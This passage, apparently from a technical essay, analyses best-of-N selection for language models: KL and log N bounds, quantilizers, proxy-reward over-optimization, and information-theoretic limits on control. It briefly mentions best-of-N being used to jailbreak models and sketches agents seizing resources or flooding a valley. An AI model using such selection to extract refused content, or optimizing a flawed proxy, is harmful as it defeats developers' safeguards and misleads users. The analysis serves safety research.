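For the Pareto score, KL divergence alone does not limit the gain. Mroueh's inequality gives no bound because the average of e^(λr) is infinite for every positive λ. Suppose a new distribution returns an answer from the top trillionth 0.36% of the time and otherwise behaves like the proposal distribution. Its divergence from the proposal is less than 0.1 nats, but its average score is above 7,000. Selection would need at least 3.6 billion draws to produce this distribution, because N draws can make no set of outputs more than N times as likely. For heavy-tailed scores, then, the number of draws limits what selection can gain, rather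 than the divergence.

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the number of nats doesn't determine how much the score improves. Cubing every score, for example, would leave the ranking, the winner and the KL divergence unchanged, but the gain could be very different. If all the answers are almost equally good, 5.91 nats of selection produce almost no improvement.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes attempts to make a measure of bits account for value, so that a second-best outcome counts for more if it is almost as good as the best. One attempt measures utility relative to the worst outcome, then takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can then make any achievement look negligible.

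A second attempt uses an idea from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He showed how to translate utilities into probabilities so that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing a cross-entropy, which is measured in bits. But an action's extra bits are then just its extra units of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits even though the preferences stay the same. The review ends without a measure that avoids both problems.

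### The nat that luck provides

Yudkowsky's measure also uses only the ordering of outcomes, so it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. It includes luck as well, so even a single random draw averages 1 nat.

A draw at percentile u scores log(1/(1 − u)) nats on his measure. Half of all random draws score at least 1 bit, a quarter at least 2 bits, and an eighth at least 3. No draw can score below zero, so low draws never offset high ones in the average. If ties are possible, the average is lower. When heads is the preferred outcome, a fair coin flip averages half a bit, since heads scores 1 bit and tails scores 0.

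The best of N draws has an average score of H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is called a harmonic number and can be derived from radioactive decay. The score of a random draw has the same distribution as the time until a radioactive atom decays, if that time averages 1. With N such atoms, the first decay takes 1/N on average, because any of the N atoms could decay first. The next takes another 1/(N − 1) on average, and the last remaining atom takes 1 more. The highest score corresponds to the time until the last decay, which is the sum of all these waits.

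For best-of-1,000, H_N is 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits, which exceeds the log N limit on KL divergence. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed subtracting the average score a process gets when measured against its own distribution. Without ties, this average is always 1 nat, so a single random draw would score zero and best-of-N would score H_N − 1. This still exceeds the KL divergence, by an amount that approaches 0.58 nats as N grows.

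In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky allows that repeated measurements, together with a utility function, may let us describe how optimized a plan is, and not just a single outcome. A single best-of-1,000 result has a standard deviation of about 1.85 bits, so it gives only a rough idea of how many candidates the selector had.

A result with a positive number of bits can be evidence against selection. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there was none. For the same reason, an answer at the 75th percentile, which is 2 bits, is almost certainly not the best of 1,000 draws.

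### Rare disasters and quantilizers

The limit on how much selection can raise any probability also applies to bad outputs. If a model recommends mixing bleach with ammonia once in a million answers, best-of-16 returns this advice at most sixteen times in a million, even if the selector always picks the most dangerous answer.

The same reasoning limits expected harm. Let c(y) be the cost of output y, never negative and possibly unknown to everyone involved. Since q(y) ≤ N·p(y) for every output,

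Σ q(y)·c(y) ≤ N · Σ p(y)·c(y).

The expected harm from the selected output is at most N times the expected harm from a single draw, provided that no output has negative harm. If some outputs prevented harm, good and bad effects could cancel so that a single draw had an expected harm of zero, and selection could then raise the expected harm above zero by removing the good outputs.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal for safer AI agents, called quantilizers, on this kind of guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting with a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top n%. Taylor showed that choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of following the original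 distribution, and choosing from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

Quantilizers are motivated by the risk that a utility function may leave out things people care about. For example, a maximizer with a badly specified goal of reducing cancer might choose to do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan if the plan has a tiny probability under the original distribution, however highly the utility function ranks it. The same applies to plans to seize resources, or to build a maximizer and hand the job over to it.

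Best-of-10 and a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth have the same guarantee on expected harm, because neither makes any answer more than ten times as likely. The quantilizer's output averages the 95th percentile, while the winner of best-of-10 averages the 91st. The quantilizer makes every answer in the top tenth ten times as likely and rules out the rest. With best-of-10, the factor is ten only at the very top of the ranking and has already fallen to 3.9 at the 90th percentile. Drawing until a candidate reaches the top tenth, as in the rewind-and-repeat procedure, is one way to build a quantilizer. Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same guarantee, but best-of-N does better when the limit is on KL divergence instead of on how much any probability can rise.

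The difference between these limits matters for safety. Beirami and colleagues suggest that an upper bound on KL divergence could help a company's risk managers guarantee that a model stays close to a safe reference model. This is reasonable for everyday behavior, but KL divergence is the wrong quantity to bound for rare disasters, because the probability of an answer can rise from one in a billion to 10% within 1.75 nats. Training may cause such a rise, though selection among a few draws cannot.

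Even the stronger guarantee is limited by the original distribution. If each draw has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, best-of-1,000 with a scorer that ranks harmful answers highest will return one 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-N this way to jailbreak models, or get them to produce what their developers trained them to refuse.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of distribution. Taylor also found that they perform poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the cost guarantee because each choice from the top tenth can make an action ten times as likely, and these factors multiply. Ten such choices can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely.

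### From outputs to effects

Suppose a language model controls a dam and writes "hold" 99% of the time and "open", which floods the valley below, 1% of the time. If a selector takes 500 draws and picks "open" whenever it appears, the chosen command is "open" 99.3% of the time. A shift of less than 4.6 nats in the distribution over commands is therefore enough to make a flood almost certain.

The KL divergence between the resulting states of the world is no larger than the divergence between the commands. This follows from the data-processing inequality again, applied to everything that happens after the model sends the command, and it assumes that selection changes only the command. The baseline is a world in which the dam receives a single random command, not one in which the model is switched off.

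The log N bound limits the probability of effects, not their size. If selecting among N draws makes an outcome certain, a single draw would have caused it with probability at least 1/N. In this example, a single draw would have had a 1 in 100 chance of flooding the valley.

Wentworth conjectured that observing n extra bits of information lets a system perform at most n extra bits of optimization. He measured optimization by how much of an arbitrary goal the system could impose on the outcome, as one measures how much of a message gets through a communication channel. He then found a counterexample.

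Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds with probability 2^(−50), and so transmits about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who knows it transmits a million bits. Those 50 bits of information therefore increase the sender's control by almost a million bits.

Even so, the password can raise the probability of an outcome only by a limited factor. Someone who lacks n bits of information can guess them, and with probability 2^(−n) will guess correctly and do exactly what an informed person would. Knowing the bits therefore makes no outcome more than 2^n times as likely as it is under guessing, which is also the limit for selection among 2^n draws. The password reaches this limit by raising the chance of getting through from 2^(−50) to 1, so it is worth 50 bits measured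 by probability, even though it unlocks a million bits.

### How much a controller has to know

A theorem from physics gives a one-for-one exchange between information and control, though it measures control differently. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller acting on a system whose state is uncertain. They measure the uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a switch equally likely to be on or off, and control by how much entropy the controller removes. They argue that controlling a system requires the ability to limit its entropy, although low entropy doesn't guarantee success, since a broken thermostat can hold a room at exactly the wrong temperature.

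They compare a blind controller, whose action can't depend on the system's state, with one that observes the state first. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy removed by the controller that observes, ΔH_open is the most entropy any blind controller can remove, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the initial state X and the controller's action C. This mutual information measures how many bits the action reveals about the state. Each bit allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

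In the simplest example, the controller can either flip a switch or leave it alone. If the switch is equally likely to be on or off, a blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty with either action. A controller that can see the switch flips it only when it is on, so the switch always ends up off, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves the theorem by treating a controller that observes as a collection of blind ones. It groups the cases by the action the controller takes. Within each group, the controller acts like a blind controller that always takes that action and faces a narrower range of initial states, so it removes at most ΔH_open bits. Grouping the initial states this way has already reduced the average uncertainty about them by I(X; C). Recombining the groups at the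 end cannot lower the final entropy, so the total reduction is at most ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The theorem also gives the minimum information needed to control a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties grow. If uncertainty about the state doubles at each step, a controller must obtain at least one bit about the state per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

*Proof Explained*, a more recent exposition, uses the theorem in reverse, to infer from a controller's results how much information it must have. In its main example, a computer picks a random 5-bit string and the controller submits a guess. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. A blind controller can remove at most 1 bit of entropy. One that sees the first four bits and always guesses that the fifth is 1 removes 2.17 bits, so an outside observer can conclude that it has at least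 1.17 bits of information, though it actually has four.

A better test narrows the gap. If the computer uses only strings ending in 1, the same controller is always right and removes 4 bits of entropy, which proves that it has at least 3 bits of information. If a wrong guess also scrambles the string, a blind controller can't reduce entropy at all, and the theorem gives the correct figure of 4 bits. The inference is weakest in environments that reduce entropy on their own. If one action always resets the system to the same state, a blind controller can remove all the entropy, so even perfect control wouldn't prove that a controller has any information.

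*Proof Explained* also stresses that ΔH_open is the most entropy a blind controller can remove from any initial distribution, not just the actual one. This is why the theorem is compatible with Wentworth's password example. Suppose the message overwrites a memory filled with a million random bits. If the initial distribution has a fixed password, a blind controller that always sends that password and the same message can remove a million bits of entropy. So ΔH_open is already a million bits, and the theorem permits an informed controller to remove that much when the password varies.

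If the selector can see the state of the world but the generator can't, the output of best-of-N carries at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats of information about the state, just as a chosen training run carries at most that much about its verifier. If the output serves as the control action, best-of-1,000 can remove at most 8.5 bits of entropy beyond what a blind controller could. This limit no longer applies if the generator can also see the state, because the theorem counts all the information in the action, whatever its source.

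Suppose a safe has a random 30-bit combination. A selector that has the combination but must choose among 1,000 random guesses opens the safe about once in a million tries. If the combination is in the model's prompt and the model can copy it, a single draw opens the safe.

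## When the scorer is only a proxy

So far the scorer has ranked answers by the true objective, but real scorers only approximate it. An answer can win its batch because it is good or because the scorer scores it too high. Best-of-N moves the distribution by the same number of nats either way, so part of that shift is toward answers with inflated scores rather than better answers.

### Dividing the nats between quality and error

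Suppose the score of each answer to the rug question is its true helpfulness plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 10 points and the error one of 17.3, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 20. The correlation ρ between score and helpfulness is then 10/20, or 0.5. Among answers with the same score, average helpfulness depends on the score in a straight line:

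average helpfulness − overall average = ρ² · (score − average score).

Gao and colleagues prove this formula for normal errors and show that it holds approximately for errors confined to a narrow range. Here ρ² is 0.25, so each extra point of score adds a quarter of a point of helpfulness, and the rest is error. The best of 1,000 answers scores about 65 points above average but is only 16 points more helpful than average.

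The winner is 3.24 standard deviations above average in score and 1.62 above average in helpfulness. The true gain is the proxy gain times the correlation between score and helpfulness, which is 0.5 here. With a perfect scorer, twelve draws would be enough to match that gain in helpfulness.

The 5.91 nats of best-of-1,000 divide in a similar way. By the chain rule for KL divergence, about 1.3 nats come from the change in how helpful the answers are, and about 4.6 come from the change in the scorer's errors among equally helpful answers. This scorer would need nearly 3,000 draws (about 7 nats) to match what a perfect scorer gets from sixteen (1.84 nats).

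A scorer like this wastes most of the selection, but it never makes things worse. Each further draw still raises average helpfulness a little.

### Errors with heavy tails

Some scorers are usually about right but occasionally wrong by a huge amount. We can model this by measuring helpfulness in units of its standard deviation and drawing the error from the Pareto distribution used earlier, with exponent 2. Most errors are then between 1 and 3, but one in 10,000 exceeds 100.

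An answer that scores 40 might have average helpfulness and an error of 40, or helpfulness of 3 and an error of 37. An error of 37 is only about 1.3 times as likely as one of 40, while helpfulness of 3 is about 90 times rarer than average helpfulness, so the score is almost all error. Among answers with a high score s, average helpfulness is only about 3/s above the overall average, so it falls as the score rises.

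| Draws | KL (nats) | True gain, perfect scorer | True gain, normal error (ρ = 0.5) | True gain, Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.003 |

Gains are measured in standard deviations of helpfulness. When the scorer's errors follow a Pareto distribution, the gain in helpfulness peaks at around eight draws and then shrinks toward zero, even though the winner's score keeps rising.

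*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for models trained with a penalty on KL divergence. If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base model. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policies become arbitrarily useful.

The Pareto example from the previous section shows why the penalty fails. Less than 0.1 nats was enough to raise the average score above 7,000 while leaving more than 99% of the answers the same as before. The proxy reward is that high even if the extra score is all error.

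Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. Still, heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimization researchers have seen in reward models so far.

### A gold reward model

Over-optimization means optimizing a proxy score so far that the true objective stops improving or gets worse. Measuring it requires the true objective, and having people judge enough answers is expensive. In 2022 Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored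 those answers with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they found that the gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

α is the rate at which the gold score first rises with d, and β controls how soon it starts to fall. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value of d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. So if a proxy works best at 32 draws, or 2.5 nats, the formula predicts no gain from 60,000 draws, or 10 nats.

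The team chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 draws before running the experiment with 60,000, so its success there is better evidence than a fit made afterward. Both coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so one could predict the best gold score for a proxy of a given size.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to random error like that in the helpfulness example. Such error can't explain a fall in the gold score, because with it the gold score always rises with the proxy. They think the gold score falls mostly because selection reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and it keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

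A generator with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. These results come from only two generator sizes.

The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. Human judges can prefer an answer that merely looks right, and the experiment leaves out that source of error. More training data led to better gold scores, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. However, the team found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

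### What the scorer has learned

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a rule. Under it, the true reward one can gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The model has a large set of possible responses. Each response's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The training data consist of M pairs of responses, each labeled with which response is better. Whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the later prompt.

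The base policy chooses among the admissible responses without any information about their rewards, so its average reward is μ. An informed policy also sees the labels. If it stays within K nats of the base policy on average, its gain over μ is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part of the proof uses the argument that gave σ√(2·KL) in the previous section. For the M part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing an unseen one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore does no better than one that knows the exact rewards of all the admissible responses in the data and picks the best, or picks an unseen response if they are all below average.

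Let Z be the gain from that ideal choice. On average at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible, so for any positive t

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[Z]) is no larger than the left side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t turns the right side into σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Nothing in this argument depends on how one trains a scorer from the labels, or on whether the labels are free of mistakes.

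Aouad and colleagues also give a method that gets close to the limit. It picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair of them once, which gives their full ranking. For each prompt, it then draws at random about e^K of the ranked responses that are admissible and returns the highest-ranked. This is best-of-N with a scorer that uses only the ranking. Its gain grows like σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which for large budgets is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. If the labels are noisy, ranking the responses by their share of wins works almost as well once M is large.

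The useful bits of selection therefore have a second limit besides log N. If p is 1/100 and the scorer was trained on M = 300,000 comparisons, this limit, log(1 + 2pM), is 8.7 nats, or 12.6 bits. Best-of-N reaches that divergence at around 16,000 draws, after which the upper limit on true reward stops rising. Doubling the comparisons raises the second limit by about one bit, as doubling the candidates does for log N.

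The bound predicts a plateau rather than a decline. If the scorer gave each response its expected reward given the labels, the true gain would equal the gain in score on average, and further selection would never hurt. The decline that Gao and colleagues found requires a scorer that overrates some responses more than its data justify.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts on coding, mathematics, creative writing and other subjects. The team grouped each prompt's responses into 300 pairs and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding data by adding prompts. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy achieved at any N.

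With error-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth proportional to √M and 0.571 for M. The results were nearly the same when the team reweighted all the candidates by the exponential of their scores instead of using best-of-N. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

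These fits are good evidence that returns to preference data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well (0.990), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M, and each fit had only ten points. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin when labels were error-free. The rule held although the gold rewards were not quite normally distributed. Their distributions were skewed toward low scores in all four prompts the team examined.

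The theory assumes that the base policy contains no information about the reward, so no improvement is possible without comparisons. A real language model has already learned a good deal about which answers are right. If it gives the correct answer to a math problem more often than any other, one can sample it many times and return the most common answer, without a scorer. The theory also assumes that different responses have unrelated rewards, whereas a real reward model starts from a pretrained language model and can score answers that weren't in its training data. The formula's constants therefore don't carry over to real systems, although the slow growth with M seems to.

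### Why more candidates can make answers worse

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much harm a given scorer's errors can do. They use ε² for the scorer's average squared error on the generator's own answers. The coverage coefficient C measures how well the generator covers the answers of an ideal policy, with lower values meaning better coverage. It is the ideal policy's probability of giving an answer divided by the generator's, averaged over the ideal policy's answers. If the ideal policy always gives the one correct answer and the generator gives it 1% of the time, C is 100.

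Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Once N is somewhat larger than C, best-of-N falls short of the ideal policy's average reward by at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε²)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term is the risk that the batch contains no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from the scorer's errors, which grows with N. Selection makes no answer more than N times as likely, so if the scorer's average squared error is ε² on ordinary answers, it can be as high as N·ε² on selected ones. The typical error can then reach √(N·ε²). With ε = 0.01, that is 0.04 for 16 draws, 0.32 for 1,000, and 1 for 10,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be of any use.

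This can happen with a scorer that is almost always right. Suppose it is exact except that it gives a perfect score to one worthless kind of answer, which the generator produces once in 10,000 attempts. The scorer's ε is then 0.01. If no other answer scores as high, best-of-16 returns the worthless answer 0.16% of the time, best-of-1,000 9.5% of the time, and best-of-10,000 63% of the time.

A well-chosen N balances the two terms, but Huang and colleagues prove that this isn't always enough. In the worst case, best-of-N loses about ε^(2/3) for every choice of N, while the best possible method loses about √(C·ε²), which is proportional to ε. With a small C and ε = 0.01, these losses are roughly 0.05 and 0.01. Best-of-N comes close to the best possible loss if N is well chosen and the ideal policy makes no answer vastly more likely than the generator does.

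They also propose a method that reaches the best possible rate. It draws N answers, uses their scores to set a threshold, and accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. A setting β caps how much more likely any answer can become at a factor of roughly 1/β. This cap resembles a quantilizer's and doesn't rise with N, so extra draws can't expose the user to ever rarer errors. In the example with the worthless answer, a factor of 100 would hold the risk at about 1%.

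The new method helped mainly when the scorer was poor. On grade-school math problems, with 8,192 draws from the small open model Phi-3-Mini and a scorer of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw. The new method raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With a better scorer of 3 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 12.1% and the new method by 12.0%. Many of the other differences were also too small for statistical significance. The team suspects they were small because each answer was simply right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-N will do well.

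The drawback is that the method adds a second setting to tune, β. Its best value depends on the coverage and the scorer's error, which are usually unknown, and the reported results use the best β for each case. The method also needs somewhat more draws to reach its better guarantee, on the order of 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3).

### Softer choices

Soft best-of-N, which picks among the candidates at random and favors those with higher scores, also limits how far extra draws can move the distribution. If scores run from 0 to R, Aminian and colleagues show that its divergence is at most

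log( N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−βR)) ).

A larger β again means a stronger preference for high scores, whereas in Huang and colleagues' method it means more caution. For a fixed β, this limit levels off at βR nats as N grows. With βR = 2, a million draws give at most 2 nats, compared with 12.82 for ordinary best-of-N.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that extra draws bring the output closer to a target distribution, made by multiplying each answer's probability under the proposal by e^(β × score) and rescaling. Here β sets the strength of selection. No other distribution has a higher average score at the same KL divergence from the proposal. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the target from the output after N draws is at most sinh²(β/2)/N nats. Fourteen draws are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats at β = 2, but the same guarantee takes about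 55,000 at β = 10. The paper's guarantees concern only the score, so they don't cover a scorer that is wrong.

Aminian and colleagues account for the scorer's errors. Their limit on the loss from ordinary best-of-N depends on the scorer's largest error on any answer. Their limit for soft best-of-N instead uses a weighted average of the errors, which is less sensitive to large ones. It also has an extra term, log(C)/β, because soft best-of-N sometimes passes over the top candidate. Here C is one over the probability that the generator gives a best answer.

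Ordinary best-of-N has the better guarantee when the scorer is accurate, because softening only adds to the loss, but soft best-of-N can have the better one when the scorer is badly wrong about a few answers. Both guarantees are upper limits on the loss, so comparing them doesn't show which method does better in a given case.

Their guarantee for best-of-N doesn't get worse as N grows. This need not contradict Huang and colleagues, because performance falls only until nearly every batch contains the answer the scorer rates highest, and then levels off.

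Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, using a 1-billion-parameter generator and another language model as the judge of true quality. With a weak scorer, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline. Users still have to choose β, and the right value depends on how far to trust the scorer.

### Repeated answers as evidence

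A scorer is most likely to be wrong about unusual answers, because its training data contained few like them. Best-of-Majority, a method from Di and colleagues, therefore draws N answers, discards any that make up less than a fraction α of the batch, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. In the earlier example, the worthless answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts would almost never survive.

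Best-of-Majority combines majority voting and Best-of-N, each of which can fail however many samples one takes. Majority voting fails if the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one, and weighting the votes with a perfect scorer may not fix this. Best-of-N fails if the scorer overrates a rare answer. Di and colleagues prove that with a suitable α, Best-of-Majority achieves the best possible worst-case loss, apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't get worse as N grows. Their proof assumes there is only one correct answer.

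On 500 competition math problems, with 500 draws each, best-of-N solved 83.6% and majority voting 86.4%. Best-of-Majority solved between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α, which is clearly better than best-of-N but at most one percentage point better than majority voting. When each method could submit ten answers and needed only one to be right, all three solved about 90%. On a harder competition set, best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of draws rose toward 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady.

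The threshold also limits what selection can do. The answers that survive have a probability of roughly α or more, so none can become more than about 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.005, that caps selection at about 5.3 nats, regardless of the number of draws. If the model produces the right answer only once in a thousand attempts, the method will usually discard it, even if the scorer would have scored it highly.

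Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, keep the rare answers and vote at a later stage. Best-of-N with an imperfect scorer is unreliable even on problems it can solve. For about 175 of the 500 math problems in one test, best-of-64 had a 10% to 90% chance of solving the problem. If the right answer is the most likely winner on such a problem, one could find it by running best-of-N many times and returning the answer that wins most often.

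Repeating the selection many times on fresh answers would take a lot of compute, so the method reuses a single batch of N answers. It repeatedly draws m of them at random with replacement and records which has the highest score. After thousands of these resamples, it returns the answer that won most often. The sample size m has to be well below N, because otherwise the batch's top-scoring answer would appear in most resamples and win every one it appeared in. With m = N, that answer would win at least 63% of the time, so the method would return the best-of-N answer.

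With 128 draws per question, this method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and scorer. For one generator and scorer, accuracy rose from 64% to 70% on competition math and from 49% to 56% on chemistry questions. On common-sense questions it made no measurable difference. The method adds negligible computation because it needs no more text from the model and no more scores.

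It has drawbacks where best-of-N is strong. If the generator rarely finds the right answer but the scorer reliably recognizes it, using m candidates instead of N lowers the chance of finding it. If the most likely winner is wrong, voting makes the wrong answer nearly certain, while ordinary best-of-N would sometimes have been right by luck.

Both voting methods need answers that can match each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Sixteen pieces of advice about a wine stain would all be worded differently, so each would get one vote.

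## Counting the bits supplied by the proposal distribution

Voting, thresholds and better scorers help a selector make better use of the answers it gets, but they don't help when the generator almost never produces good ones. We can count the generator's contribution in bits, on the same scale as the selector's.

### Two ratios

As before, let T be the target set, p the proposal distribution and q the distribution after selection. We also need a reference measure u, which is a baseline distribution to count from, such as uniformly random strings. Then

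log₂[q(T)/u(T)] = log₂[q(T)/p(T)] + log₂[p(T)/u(T)],

because p(T) cancels when one multiplies the two ratios on the right. The left side is the number of bits by which generator and selector together raise the chance of success above the baseline. The first term on the right is the selection bits, which can't exceed log₂ N. The second is the proposal bits. No number of draws limits these. Their only ceiling is log₂[1/u(T)], which a generator reaches by succeeding every time.

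Suppose the answers to a question are 1,000-bit strings (125 characters), and 2^600 of the 2^1000 possible strings are acceptable. A uniformly random string is then acceptable with probability 2^(−400). A language model that gives an acceptable answer one time in 1,000, or about 2^(−10), supplies 390 proposal bits. Best-of-1,000 with a perfect scorer succeeds 63% of the time, which is 632 times the model's rate, so selection adds 9.3 bits. The total is 399.3 of the 400 possible bits. The missing 0.7 bits correspond to the 37% chance that all 1,000 answers are unacceptable.

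If the model instead succeeds with probability 2^(−300), it is still 100 bits better than random strings, and best-of-1,000 adds 9.97 bits, slightly more than before. But the chance of success is only about 2^(−290), and a 50% chance would take more than 10^90 draws.

The 400 bits are like 400 independent requirements, each of which a random string meets half the time. Every answer from the first model meets 390 of them and meets the other ten only by chance, so about a thousand draws are enough to find one that meets them all. The second model meets 300 only by chance, and the probability that any of ten billion draws from it would succeed is about 2^(−267). Wentworth applies the same arithmetic to hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). Each independent skill that only half of all people have doubles the number of candidates an employer must test, so testing everyone on Earth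 gives at most about 34 bits. Real requirements overlap, as Wentworth notes of skill in mathematics and in writing, so a list of them usually amounts to fewer bits than its length suggests.

### Changing the baseline

In the first example, the generator supplied 98% of the bits, but that figure depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the developers already had an earlier model that gave an acceptable answer one time in 100,000. Measured from that model, the new one supplies only 6.6 bits, while selection still supplies 9.3.

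| Reference measure | Its chance of success | Proposal bits | Selection bits | Generator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000-bit strings | 2^(−400) | 390.0 | 9.3 | 98% |
| Random grammatical text | 2^(−100) | 90.0 | 9.3 | 91% |
| Earlier model | 1 in 100,000 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 42% |

The selection bits don't depend on u, because u doesn't appear in q(T)/p(T). The log₂ N limit therefore holds without any baseline beyond the proposal distribution, but any claim that the generator contributes more than the selector requires one.

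The earlier model is a good baseline for a developer deciding whether to train further or sample more. The new model's 6.6 bits over that baseline are equivalent to a hundredfold increase in sampling, since the earlier model would need about 100,000 draws to match the new model's best-of-1,000. As long as success is rare, each extra bit from the proposal distribution halves the number of draws needed.

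A uniform baseline is better for measuring how far a system is from having no knowledge of the problem. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, use "active information" to mean the logarithm of a search's chance of hitting its target divided by the chance under a baseline. They use it to measure how much problem-specific knowledge has gone into the search. Their usual baseline is uniform, following Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which treats outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. On a finite set, the uniform distribution also has the most entropy.

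Another argument for the uniform baseline comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no search method beats blind sampling on average over all possible problems. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, proves a stronger result. If uniform sampling hits a target of a given size with probability p₀, then a fixed search can succeed with probability q₀ or more on at most a fraction p₀/q₀ of all targets of that size. For a generator that makes one draw, the proof is short. Every string belongs to the same fraction of these targets, so the generator's average success rate over them is exactly p₀. Its success rate can therefore reach q₀ on at most a fraction p₀/q₀ of them.

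In the example, the model can succeed at least one time in 1,000 on at most one in 2^390 of the target sets with 2^600 members. The 390 proposal bits measure how unusual it is for a generator to suit its target this well. But the targets people care about are far from a random sample of all sets of strings, so the bound doesn't determine how many of them one generator can suit this well.

Montañez also limits success by the information available to the search. Suppose the target varies from problem to problem. The average chance that a query succeeds is then at most

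(I + D + 1) / log₂(1/p₀).

Here I is the mutual information, in bits, between the target and whatever the search can consult, such as training data or a scorer. D, also in bits, is the KL divergence of the distribution of targets from a uniform one, so it is large if the same few targets recur. If we treat the model and selector together as a one-query search, succeeding 63% of the time on targets that start 400 bits away requires I and D to total at least 252 bits. A selector that makes one choice among 1,000 can't account for most of that.

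#### Spelling, file formats and prompts

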